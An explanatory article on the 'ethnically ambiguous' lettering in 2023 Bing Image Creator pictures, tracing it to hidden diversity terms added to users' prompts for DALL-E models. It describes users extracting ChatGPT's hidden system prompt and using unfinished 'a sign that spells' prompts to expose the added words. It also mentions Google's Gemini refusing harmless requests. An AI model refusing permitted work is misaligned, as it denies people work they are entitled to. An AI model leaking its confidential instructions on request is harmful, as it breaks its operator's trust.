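# The "ethnically ambiguous" text in Bing Image Creator pictures and the hidden rewriting of prompts

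## What did users find in the images?

In October and November 2023, people using Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft service that turns written descriptions into pictures, found the words "ethnically ambiguous" in some of their images, though they had not typed anything like that. The words, often badly misspelled, appeared in comic strips, cartoon captions and a mock security-camera still. Most people who looked into it concluded that the service was quietly adding words about race to users' requests, and that the image software sometimes drew those words into the picture.

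The best-known example shows Homer Simpson, the yellow-skinned father in the cartoon series *The Simpsons*, with dark skin. A user of X (formerly Twitter) called @DerekPutin posted it on 26 November 2023 and said the request was for the "guy with swords pointed at him meme" with Homer as the guy. The picture also contained writing, about which @DerekPutin said, "I have no idea where Ethinically Ambigaus came from." Another user, @fireh9lly, shared the picture and wrote that DALL-E 3, the image model, had a racial bias from its training data. To counter it, @fireh9lly said, the system occasionally inserted race words other than "white" into a request at random, "but this leads to bizarre overspill like this". *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, is the main record of the affair and reports that @fireh9lly's post drew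 more than 25,000 likes in a day.

### The service and the model behind it

DALL-E 3 is a text-to-image model, an AI model that makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained the model on images paired with captions, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document about the model's risks and what OpenAI did to reduce them.

Image services sometimes change a user's prompt before it reaches the image model. This is called prompt rewriting, and the text the model receives is the revised prompt. The programmer Simon Willison gave a harmless example on his weblog in October 2023. He was using DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and had some pictures of a pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Grand Prix. When he typed "Add a walrus", ChatGPT turned those three words into a full description, starting "Photo of a", and passed that to the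 image model. Willison could read the revised prompt, but *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Baumann, 2026) describes commercial services as still revising prompts silently, in a step that users typically can neither see nor switch off.

People on social media in 2023 mostly called this "prompt injection". The name is confusing because in computer security, prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. In the Bing case, if the usual explanation is right, the company running the service added the words to users' prompts.

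Image Creator was about a year old by then. In *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun*, Microsoft's Liat Ben-Zur (2022) announced a limited preview in October 2022, when the service ran on the older DALL-E 2. A fuller launch followed in March 2023, according to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), an investigation into extremists' use of the tool.

Microsoft switched Bing Image Creator to DALL-E 3 over several days, starting with a limited group of users in late September. On Friday 29 September Mikhail Parakhin, an executive responsible for Bing, wrote that the new model should reach everyone by that evening, in a post quoted in Neowin's *Bing Image Creator officially supports DALL-E 3*. So many people tried it that weekend that pictures took longer than usual to appear, and OnMSFT, a site that follows Microsoft, quotes Parakhin on 1 October promising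 more processors. The watchdog group Media Matters dates the general release to 3 October, about a week after the first select users got access. The first known posts about the stray phrase are from 2 October, a day before the official release but well after the model had started reaching ordinary users.

In *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, Microsoft advertised two improvements that look slightly awkward in hindsight. It promised more accurate text in images, and it said that DALL-E 3 "follows the user's prompt with even more precision and reliability" than earlier models. The announcement doesn't mention changes to prompts, and neither does Microsoft's short help page, *What is Image Creator?*, which promises "a set of images matching that prompt".

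At first, people could use DALL-E 3 only through Bing. Later in October, OpenAI opened the model to paying ChatGPT customers, as Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3* reported, and on 6 November it gave programmers access through its developer interface. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator* page now lists DALL-E 3 as one of several available models.

### From 2 October to late November

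The earliest post that Know Your Meme traced is from 2 October, when an X user called @lovecrypt pointed out the words "ethnically ambiguous" in an AI-generated picture and called them "prompt-injected". The same explanation, that the phrase had been added to the prompt, went viral eight weeks later. In a second post, replying to someone who had found the phrase in their own picture, @lovecrypt mocked developers for adding it to every prompt "instead of just writing better code".

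A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes how users discovered in 2022 that OpenAI was adding words such as "black" or "female" to DALL-E 2 prompts. OpenAI had written about its technique that year in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. Anyone who remembered this would have had reason to suspect that prompts were being rewritten when the odd lettering appeared in Bing's images.

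Two of the early pictures involve the rapper Drake. One, also posted on 2 October, came from a prompt for security-camera footage of a bear chasing an injured Drake in a forest. The prompt included the words "succumb to his mortal injuries" but did not mention ethnicity, and Drake is so famous that his appearance hardly needed describing. The other, a comic strip posted by @StyledApe on 4 October, has the phrase in its fourth panel. It received a little over 2,000 likes in two months.

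On the same day, another user wrote that if you asked "the bing AI" for a cartoon with a caption but did not say what the caption should be, "it usually chooses the name of a race". A user called @neilkli replied with a picture containing garbled versions of "ethnically ambiguous". This observation is more useful than the Drake pictures because it suggests that the words appeared when users asked for writing in a picture without specifying the text. But it is one person's impression, not based on a count.

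Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed the matter briefly on 14 October. After that, there is little record of further discussion until the Homer picture, which appeared 55 days after @lovecrypt's post. The explanation attached to the Homer picture passed 25,000 likes in a day, whereas one of the better-known October posts took two months to gather 2,000.

The Homer picture was probably both funnier and a better demonstration than the comic. A stray phrase in a comic could pass for ordinary AI gibberish, but Homer has a fixed and widely known look, so viewers could see at once that his skin color was wrong and read the apparent reason in the same picture. Other users replied with their own examples. Two days later, Know Your Meme's *Why Is AI Inserting The Phrase 'Ethnically Ambiguous' Into AI-Generated Images?* (2023) covered the story for a general audience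 and referred to "a Black Homer Simpson".

### How good the record is

Nearly all of this evidence comes from screenshots and social media posts, most of which survive because a meme encyclopedia collected them. The prompts are known only from what the posters said they had typed. People post strange pictures and delete dull ones, so we can't estimate how often the words appeared from these few examples, and having many more like them wouldn't help.

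Users wrote as though they knew the frequency. @lovecrypt wrote of "every user prompt". The person with the caption puzzle wrote "usually", though only about cartoons with an open caption. Know Your Meme wrote in a heading of its explainer that the phrase appeared in "every other photo", and @fireh9lly described the insertions as occasional and random. These claims can't all be right, and some were plainly jokes or exaggerations. Nobody seems to have run the same few prompts several hundred times in October 2023 and counted the results.

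Two accounts from the same website also differ on a minor detail. The explainer says @neilkli wrote the post about captions, while the encyclopedia entry says @neilkli replied to it.

It is also not always clear which service produced a picture. The early October examples almost certainly came from Bing. In *Hands on with Bing Image Creator*, the education writer Leon Furze (2023) noted on 9 October that OpenAI had not yet released DALL-E 3 on its own website or in ChatGPT, which left Microsoft as the main public source. By 26 November that had changed, and the quoted posts about Homer mention DALL-E 3 but not Bing, so that picture could have come from ChatGPT. The lesser-known pictures from the first week are therefore better evidence about Microsoft's service than the famous Homer picture.

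Furze published a signed and dated account of testing Bing for bias, and he did not report seeing the phrase "ethnically ambiguous". When he asked for a CEO, he got young, attractive, brown-haired women. The scientist was also a young woman, and the teacher was much the same Black woman in almost every attempt, but athletes and mechanics were muscular white men. Furze inferred "a very heavy-handed rule being applied post training", something like an instruction to draw a woman whenever the prompt contains "CEO".

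That is a different mechanism from the random race words that @fireh9lly described, and Furze could not see inside the system either. A handful of pictures is not enough to decide between the two explanations. Still, he inferred a hidden intervention from the faces alone, without any lettering, so the general suspicion is somewhat stronger than it would be from the meme pictures alone.

Furze also recorded the model's poor spelling. His prompt for an advertisement for "amazing lemon scented coffee" produced a picture reading "AMAZING LEMON SCNNITED C OFFEE". There, the model misspelled words that Furze had typed himself. "Ethinically Ambigaus" is the same sort of error, so only the source of the words needs a special explanation.

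### What users made of it

By late November the account given by @lovecrypt and @fireh9lly was the standard one, but nobody in a position to know had confirmed it. Know Your Meme wrote only that engineers "may have attempted" to correct a bias this way. The explainer is a bit bolder, saying that @lovecrypt may have been right after all, but it supports this with the post about cartoon captions, which is another user's sighting, and cites nobody at Microsoft or OpenAI.

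Not everyone accepted this account. In forum threads about the Homer picture, one commenter thought the model might have produced the phrase by itself. The prompt said "guy", which doesn't specify an ethnicity, and the commenter argued that the model had interpreted the word as "ethnically ambiguous". Putting the meme's name in quotation marks, in this view, would have prevented the problem. This doesn't explain the Drake pictures well, because their surviving prompt doesn't contain "guy". The person who thought that Bing "chooses" the name of a race for its captions had also attributed the decision to the model.

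Others accepted that someone had added words to the prompts but disagreed about how. One suggested a search-and-replace that turned "guy" into "ethnically ambiguous guy". Another thought it was more likely a hidden instruction, placed before or after the user's text, to make all humans ethnically ambiguous unless the user stated otherwise. On that view, the model had mistakenly treated the phrase as the character's name. Either explanation would fit the Homer picture.

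Some users also confused the added keywords with training. One forum user called the explanation senseless, arguing that keywords would not fix a biased set of training images, and that a model trained on few pictures of Black people would draw them badly whatever the prompt. Several people replied that the words went into the prompt after training had finished. Both sides had a point, because they were talking about separate defects. Extra words will not help if a model draws some groups poorly even when asked for them. But if it draws a white person nearly every time the user leaves race unstated, a few added words can change the result.

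### What the companies said

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI is known to have said anything about the phrase "ethnically ambiguous", including whether either company added it to Bing prompts.

Microsoft responded to other complaints about Image Creator in the same weeks. When Bellingcat asked about antisemitic pictures made with the tool, a spokesperson replied in general terms about "a range of guardrails and filters". Users also complained that those filters blocked too much. Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* quoted Parakhin's reply on X on 11 October: "Yes, we received some reports, looking deeper, improving the moderation system." Microsoft may have thought two misspelled words in a Drake comic were too minor to need an answer, but by the end of November they had reached a much larger audience.

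OpenAI came closer to confirming the users' explanation. In its system card, dated the day of the Bing release, it described in general terms how it transformed prompts, including by giving the people in them specific attributes. That fits the explanation but is too general to confirm it, and it doesn't establish what happened inside Bing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bellingcat that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3". The spokesperson was answering a question about hateful images, so it's unclear whether the remark also covers words about ethnicity, and it doesn't show which company wrote the phrase that ended up in the pictures.

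## How did words the user never typed get drawn into the picture?

The added words were probably drawn because the image model received them and the user's words as a single piece of text. Suppose someone asks for a cartoon of a man at a bus stop with a caption, but doesn't say what the caption should be. The prompt doesn't give the man's race, so the service adds the word "Black" and sends everything to the model. The service's designers meant the word to describe the man, but the picture also needs a caption, and nothing in the text rules out using "Black" for it.

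Image models can draw words from their prompts because companies train them to. Betker, Goh and colleagues explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3. The captions that people write for online pictures often leave out details, including any writing in the picture. OpenAI therefore built a separate model to write new captions, and made sure these could include prominent words from the image. It then trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95 percent machine-written captions and 5 percent original ones. A machine-written caption might mention a red door and the word "BAKERY" above it. Both "red" and "BAKERY" are words in the caption, although the first describes the door's color and the second is the lettering on the wall.

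Clear wording helps to separate text that should appear in the picture from text that only describes it. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a poster with a slogan in "bold typography" and puts the slogan in quotation marks. A race term added to the end of a prompt has no such wording or punctuation to show its role. Before the image model starts drawing, a program called a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which guide the model as it gradually turns random noise into a picture. If the usual account of the leak is right, the added words went through that encoder together with the user's words, and nothing marked them as description only.

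A word can also affect a picture in two ways at once. Betker and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg that DALL-E 2 does not limit each word to one meaning. That would explain how Homer could have both dark skin and the words "Ethinically Ambigaus" in the same picture.

The encoder may also explain the spelling. It breaks text into tokens, chunks that often stand for whole words, so the image model has to infer the spelling of words it doesn't receive letter by letter. Betker and colleagues suspect that this is why DALL-E 3 drops letters or adds extra ones. "Ethinically" has an extra letter, and "Ambigaus" is missing one. The image model almost certainly drew the phrase itself, because a separate program stamping a label onto the finished picture would presumably have spelled it correctly.

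### The Homer picture, step by step

Nobody is known to have published the revised prompt for the Homer picture, so this is a reconstruction:

1. @DerekPutin asked for the "guy with swords pointed at him meme", with the swords pointing at Homer Simpson.
2. The service's software found a person of unstated race in the prompt. "Guy" fits that description, and a simple check could easily miss that the guy was Homer.
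3. The service added "ethnically ambiguous", perhaps next to "guy" or perhaps at the end.
4. The image model received all of this as one text. It gave Homer darker skin, and it also drew the phrase as lettering.

The word "meme" probably mattered in the last step, because memes usually have writing on them and the user hadn't supplied any. Users can also ask for a comic panel or a captioned cartoon without supplying the words. Security-camera footage often has a time or camera name in the corner, which may be why the phrase appeared in the picture of Drake and the bear even though its prompt didn't ask for text.

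The added words are therefore most likely to appear when a picture calls for writing and the user hasn't said what it should be. A mountain landscape has no obvious place for letters, and if the user has provided a slogan for a sign, the model is much more likely to draw the slogan than an added race term.

### The sign tests of July 2022

Users had exploited this weakness more than a year earlier to find out what OpenAI was doing to prompts for DALL-E 2. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a new technique for making pictures of people more diverse. The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without stating race or gender, but it didn't say what the technique was.

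The same day, a Twitter user named Andy Baio asked DALL-E 2 for "a sign that spells" and left the sentence unfinished. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was simply adding race and gender keywords to some prompts.

The test was clever because any words added to the end of the prompt would complete the sentence. If the service added "black", the model received "a sign that spells black", which is an ordinary request. The lettering wasn't always correct, and Offert and Phan note that DALL-E 2 often produced roughly the right letters in the wrong arrangement.

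Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, got similar results, which appeared in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). His unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". Another unfinished prompt, for pixel art of a person with a text sign, produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". When Zhang asked for a stick figure in front of a sign, he got a man with "BLACK MALE" written below.

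In all three pictures the lettering matches the person. A single added term that affects both the figure and the sign would produce that match, but random lettering would not. Training pictures could explain "BLACK" on a protest sign, since the word appears on many of them, but that explanation is harder to believe for "BLACK MALE" under a pixel-art stick figure.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. If a prompt described a generic person without giving race or gender, the system added them "with weights based on the world's population", so groups with more people in the world would come up more often. OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to DALL-E 2 to run its own tests, but the company's admission closely matches the users' pictures.

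OpenAI said that the technique was for prompts describing a person, but Baio's prompt, as Offert and Phan give it, mentions a sign and no person. The software's check may have been cruder than OpenAI implied. The added words could even have put the people in Baio's pictures, since "a sign that spells woman" might well produce a woman holding a sign.

### Open captions on Bing

According to Know Your Meme's *AI Comics*, four AI-generated comic panels came with an October 2023 remark that Bing usually filled an open caption with the name of a race. This looks like an accidental repeat of the sign tests. The request for an open caption doesn't stop mid-sentence as Baio's did, but it leaves the same space for an added word.

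"The name of a race" also suggests that more than one term was turning up. If so, Bing's service may have been choosing from several terms, as DALL-E 2's did, with "ethnically ambiguous" among them. This inference is tentative because it rests on one post.

A user could have checked this fairly simply by asking for the same cartoon many times and stating the character's race in half the prompts. If Bing added terms only to underspecified prompts, the stray race names should have disappeared from the pictures where the user had given a race. Supplying the caption should also have reduced them. Without such a comparison, the observation supports the explanation less strongly than Zhang's tests did for DALL-E 2.

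### Why ChatGPT rewrote prompts

By the time of DALL-E 3, OpenAI had a reason to rewrite prompts that was unrelated to race. The model had learned mostly from long captions, so it worked best with long prompts, but most people type short ones. Betker and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, expand the prompt first. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a paragraph about a large, vibrant bird swooping over a sunlit field toward a scarecrow in tattered clothes.

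On DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts, an AI judge found that 70.4 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures matched the request when the model received the short prompt, and 81.0 percent when it received the expanded one. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes prompt expansion as typical of image generators and uses "Generate a banana" as its example.

But once a language model fills in details, some of them will concern how people look. The instructions that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 contain no rule about race or gender, but in one worked example "a man holding a sword" becomes "a pale figure with long white hair" in a dark forest. The user in the example hadn't mentioned skin color, so the expanded prompt added it. A company that expands prompts therefore has to accept whatever appearance the language model supplies or give it rules about people.

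Added words can affect the picture. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined prompts that OpenAI had rewritten for DALL-E 3 and found that the word "traditional" appeared often in those for some activities. The study also compared the rewritten prompts behind pictures of people in traditional dress with those behind other pictures, and concluded that rewriting may contribute to such dress. This is a correlation, but it fits the way the system works.

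### The leaked instructions

In ChatGPT, GPT-4 talked to the user and wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, as OpenAI explained in its system card. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, saw this in the data passing between ChatGPT and a web browser. The finished prompts were in messages marked as coming from the "assistant", which is ChatGPT, and addressed to "dalle.text2im", the image tool.

GPT-4 was following a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from a company to a language model that users don't normally see. Dustin Miller got ChatGPT to reproduce these instructions and shared them in October 2023. GPT-4 had to "include DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms", keep these descriptions short, and avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It could use "various" or "diverse" only for groups of more than three people.

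The instructions also made an exception: "Don't alter memes, fictional character origins, or unseen people."

Language models often make things up, so ChatGPT could have invented the system prompt it recited. Willison thought this very unlikely, because language models are good at repeating text from earlier in a conversation and he had never seen a documented case of a leaked prompt being wrong. He also extracted the prompt independently. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* added that different accounts got the same text, which would be strange if ChatGPT were inventing it each time. It also noted that nobody had officially confirmed the prompt.

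ChatGPT's behavior also fits the instructions, which call for each description to begin with the type of image. The first four pelican prompts it wrote for Willison began with "Photo", "Illustration", "Watercolor painting" and "Vector image".

The best evidence that such instructions existed comes from OpenAI, which wrote in its system card that it had tuned ChatGPT's rewriting "to specify more diverse descriptions of people", and that the released version did this through the system prompt alone. OpenAI had also tested a second rewriting step by another language model, but left it out of the initial release. Only the exact wording of the instructions depends on the leak.

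### What the pictures suggest about Bing

ChatGPT's instructions make exceptions for memes and fictional characters, and the request for a Homer Simpson meme falls under both. If GPT-4 had followed those instructions, it should have left him yellow. If the picture came from Bing, either Bing had no such exceptions or they failed to work.

The picture might have come from ChatGPT instead, in which case the rule existed but didn't work. That is quite possible, because language models don't follow every instruction every time, and OpenAI admitted that its rewriting sometimes gave human features to things that weren't human. Developers noticed something similar in the version of DALL-E 3 that OpenAI sold to programmers. In a forum thread titled *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one mentioned getting "a South Asian Dark Elf". The developer considered this a minor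 drawback, worth accepting for less biased pictures.

The phrase itself is a better clue. ChatGPT's instructions to GPT-4 were to use direct terms and not to refer to descent "abstractly". "Ethnically ambiguous" is about as abstract as a description of descent can be. If GPT-4 was following these rules, it should have written something like "a Korean man".

The Drake pictures also suggest that Bing was probably not using the instructions that leaked from ChatGPT, or at least not the same version. The leaked instructions told GPT-4 not to depict public figures and to replace celebrities' names with generic descriptions. In an example from OpenAI's system card, "Lebron James" became "a professional basketball player". But in early October, Bing accepted prompts naming Drake, and Know Your Meme describes one result as a comic featuring the rapper. A difference between Bing and ChatGPT wouldn't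 be surprising, because OpenAI said that even its own ChatGPT and developer interfaces sometimes had different safeguards.

Bing may have used something closer to the DALL-E 2 method, adding a short term to the user's prompt and leaving the rest unchanged. When a language model rewrites the whole request, a race term normally ends up attached to a person in a complete sentence. An image generator is more likely to treat a loose term as a caption. But a language model could also have produced the phrase "ethnically ambiguous" to avoid naming a particular ethnicity, and we can't tell from the pictures alone which happened.

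### Could the words have come from somewhere else?

Chance is a poor explanation for the phrase. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a user's account of testing the older model, says that it spelled words correctly only "by utter coincidence". Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text was rare in generated pictures "unless it's in the prompt". DALL-E 3 was much better at lettering, so a stray English word would be less remarkable, but that doesn't explain why the same unusual pair of words appeared in a security-camera still, a comic and a *Simpsons* meme.

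Training pictures can supply words that a user didn't ask for. According to the same account of DALL-E 2, the model was bad at spelling but could reliably write "STOP" on a stop sign. Nearly all stop signs have that word on them, so a model can learn the letters as part of the object. For "ethnically ambiguous" to appear in this way, the phrase would have to be common lettering in comics, memes and security footage, and there's no reason to think it is.

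A hidden addition to the prompt explains all of these pictures more easily than separate hoaxes by posters who typed the phrase themselves. Two accounts posted examples on 2 October and others followed within days, well before the phrase was famous enough to be worth faking. But with only screenshots, it's hard to rule out a hoax for any single picture.

### How strong is the evidence?

The explanation is confirmed for DALL-E 2, because OpenAI said it added race and gender to prompts and users' tests produced signs showing the added words. For ChatGPT, GPT-4's rewriting of prompts and its instructions to specify people's descent are well documented. Neither case establishes what Bing Image Creator did in October 2023.

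Microsoft's own documents come fairly close to explaining how this happened. *What is prompt transformation?* says that a language model enriches prompts for DALL-E 3 to produce "more diverse and higher-quality images". *Learn how to work with the DALL-E models* lists reducing bias as one purpose of this rewriting. But both pages are about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service for businesses and programmers, and the sample response in the first has a timestamp from July 2024, long after the pictures appeared.

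In the only document about Bing itself, from February 2024, Microsoft wrote that Copilot in Bing, the new name for its AI search and chat service, might use a language model to add details to an ambiguous prompt. It called this "prompt enrichment". The description covers the service in general, and Microsoft didn't mention race, gender or diversity in connection with it.

Microsoft rewrote prompts for diversity in one product that used DALL-E 3, and used a language model to fill out prompts in Bing. Together with the pictures and the 2022 precedent, this makes it very likely that Image Creator also added diversity terms. This is still an inference, because nobody outside the companies is known to have seen a revised Bing prompt containing the words "ethnically ambiguous".

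Testing it now would be difficult. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a later version of the Azure page, says that existing deployments no longer work and directs customers to newer image models. Microsoft has also announced on the Image Creator site that DALL-E 3 will be retired there. Even a working copy of the model wouldn't settle the question without the software Bing placed in front of it in October 2023.

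## Why were diversity terms added, and did adding them work?

OpenAI added diversity terms because its image models drew mostly white people when users didn't specify a race. The terms could make pictures more varied, but the service added them inconsistently and sometimes where they made no sense.

In 2023 OpenAI gave an early version of DALL-E 3 to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord, a chat platform. The people in the pictures it made were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe people in more varied ways. Without that tuning, DALL-E 3 could also produce very similar pictures each time it received the same prompt, if the prompt gave few details. OpenAI's main example was the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian", for which it published pictures from before and after the change.

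Microsoft has published no comparable account of Bing, but it was using the same image model and would have faced the same problem.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its first result in July 2022, for DALL-E 2. It said users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL-E 2's pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the company introduced its new technique. OpenAI attributed this figure to an "internal evaluation" and didn't give the number of users, the prompts or the rates before and after.

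If the figure compares the share of users who said yes, then at most about 8 percent can have said yes before the change, because 12 times any higher number would be more than 100 percent. But the rate could have risen from 8 percent to 96 percent, or only from 1 percent to 12 percent. The measure was also less demanding than OpenAI's stated goal that pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population, since a user might answer yes after seeing one Asian woman among a dozen white men.

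For DALL-E 3, OpenAI published scores for six versions of the rewriting system. ChatGPT always rewrote the prompt first, with or without instructions tuned for diversity. In four of the versions, either GPT-4 or a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained further for the task then rewrote it again.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
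| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (released) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks, which OpenAI described as "capturing our idealized behavior". In its demographic tests, OpenAI checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and how often it chose each group.

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, which had about a fifth of the improvement achieved in testing. Tuning the instructions had raised the score by 3.2 points, and adding a second rewrite by GPT-3.5 would have raised it by another 13.1. OpenAI left out the second rewrite because of trade-offs involving extra waiting time, performance and user experience.

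The scores are useful for ranking the six versions, but OpenAI warned that they "are only meaningful in relation to each other", so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64 percent of pictures were suitably diverse. The scores also appear to be based on the revised prompts, which means a prompt for "a Black veterinarian" could count as a success even if DALL-E 3 drew someone else. Because OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it tested, it's hard to know whether a gap of 3.2 points is more than chance.

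### A later test of DALL-E 3

OpenAI published more informative numbers in March 2025, when it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two systems on underspecified prompts. When the prompt described one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 90 percent of the people DALL-E 3 drew were white and 86 percent were male. For groups, the figures were 81 and 61 percent.

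These are poor results for a system that was supposed to vary the people it drew. ChatGPT was still passing the prompts to DALL-E 3 in this test and could have rewritten them, but OpenAI didn't say what instructions ChatGPT had by then, so we can't judge from this test how well the original 2023 instructions worked.

The gender result is odd because the pictures in the 2023 trial showed mostly women. The most likely reason is that the prompts were different. Trial users asked for whatever they liked, but the 2025 test used a fixed set of prompts that included occupations such as doctor and construction worker. If so, DALL-E 3 had no single gender bias that a simple rule could correct. An instruction to draw more men might have balanced the trial pictures but skewed the pictures of doctors further toward men.

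### When the added words did damage

OpenAI called adding specific details to a vague prompt "grounding". It admitted to problems with "over-grounding", or adding details that don't belong, and published two examples in its system card.

The first picture shows an elderly gentleman in mid-century clothes reading a newspaper in a park. When the prompt called him "an elderly Japanese gentleman", with no other changes, the blurred scenery behind him changed too, even though "Japanese" described only the man.

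A related example is a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist also tended to look Asian, although the prompt didn't specify her race. Her appearance didn't change in the same way when the prompt described him as African. So a diversity term can affect people it doesn't describe, and it's hard to predict which terms will do this.

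In the second, sillier example of over-grounding, a prompt described tiny potato kings on thrones, overlooking a kingdom of potato farms. In another version, the rewriting had added "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" among the potato citizens, next to a young white woman with freckles. The scene didn't need human ethnicities, but the system had apparently treated it as an underspecified prompt about people.

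The Homer Simpson picture seems to combine both errors. The service probably added a race term to a subject that didn't need one, as with the potato kings, since Homer's yellow skin is part of the character. The term also affected more than the person, as with the Japanese gentleman, but in Homer's picture it became lettering. OpenAI's examples don't include stray lettering, perhaps because ChatGPT worked its additions into full sentences.

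### What outsiders found

Shortly after DALL-E 3 came to ChatGPT, the AI researcher Yennie Jun tested it in *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* with the prompts "an image of a person", "an image of a man" and "an image of a woman". Jun made 20 pictures for each prompt in English and in each of five other languages. The file names contained the revised prompts, so Jun could see what ChatGPT had added.

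None of Jun's prompts mentioned ethnicity, but 66 percent of the revised prompts did. When the original prompt used only the word "person", 40 percent of the revised prompts described a woman and 35 percent a man. At this stage, the rewriting did roughly what OpenAI wanted. Jun judged the pictures more diverse overall than those from two rival image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, but called the diversity "artificially induced".

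But the rewriting had its own biases. Of the revised prompts that described a woman, 35 percent described her as young and only 13 percent as elderly. In its trial, OpenAI had found too many young women in the pictures, and ChatGPT was now writing prompts that specified them. The phrase "young Asian woman" appeared 23 times, and many of the resulting faces were nearly identical.

In March and April 2024, whether DALL-E 3 added diversity terms seemed to depend on small details of wording. When Brookings asked it for "a group of rich people", the revised prompt began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Without the words "a group of", the revised prompt didn't mention diversity, and ten pictures showed little of it. Even with those words, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a group with some diversity.

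Brookings also made 20 pictures of "a successful person". All 20 people appeared to be young white men, and none of the revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The instructions that leaked in October 2023 had told ChatGPT to specify each person's descent and gender. Either OpenAI had changed them before Brookings ran its test, the version Brookings tested had different ones, or the language model was not following them.

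Twenty pictures is a small sample, but 20 out of 20 is unlikely to be chance. It also shows that the image model's default hadn't changed. Brookings found that typing "diverse and representative" into the prompt produced more varied people, so the words worked when DALL-E 3 received them.

The rewriting could also add stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* covers 206 nationalities and five everyday activities, with one DALL-E 3 picture for each combination. OpenAI's rewriting added "diverse" more often than any other word, but "traditional" appeared in 88.46 percent of the revised prompts for couples cooking at home, compared with 31.5 percent for people drinking coffee and 0.97 percent for someone working on a laptop. One revised prompt, for a Saudi couple cooking, described them as "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire".

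Among pictures with traditional clothing, 50.3 percent had "traditional" in the revised prompt, compared with 16.6 percent of the others. The rewriting probably isn't the only cause, because about half of the pictures with traditional clothing came from revised prompts without the word. Timing might also explain part of the difference between activities. The cooking and soccer prompts dated from early 2025 and the others from late 2025, and OpenAI could have changed its rewriting in between.

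### The cost in historical accuracy

The race of the people in a historical scene is often on record, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how diversity terms affect pictures of such scenes. Their test, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. A language model labeled each group's race or gender using Wikipedia. Two human annotators checked 130 of the cases and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

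The researchers asked DALL-E 3 for the faces of each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then classified the faces. Adding a diversity phrase lowered accuracy about which races were present from 64.9 percent to about 56.5 percent, and lowered accuracy for gender from 78.4 percent to about 70.7 percent.

Wan and colleagues summarize this as an 11.03 percent loss of accuracy and a 181.66 percent increase in the gap between the diversity in the pictures and the diversity in the historical record. The increase comes mostly from gender, where the gap had been small and roughly quadrupled. For race, the gap grew by a little more than half.

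The researchers took their diversity phrases from earlier studies, adapting one, and added them to every prompt, including those where OpenAI's system might not have added anything about race. The study therefore measures the effect of adding such phrases to historical scenes, and we can't use it to estimate how often ChatGPT or Bing made this mistake. DALL-E 3 also got many of the groups wrong without any added phrase, so the diversity terms made an existing weakness worse.

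In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it made the same kind of error and gave users racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

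Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, didn't mention prompt rewriting. "Tuning" might mean extra training, hidden instructions or both, and OpenAI had used the same word for changes to ChatGPT's system prompt. Google's account therefore doesn't establish that the Gemini and Bing pictures, which people often mention together, had the same cause. Both sets of pictures do show the same basic mistake, since a German soldier in 1943 and Homer Simpson each have an expected appearance that the user doesn't need to spell out.

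### Does rewriting fix the bias or hide it?

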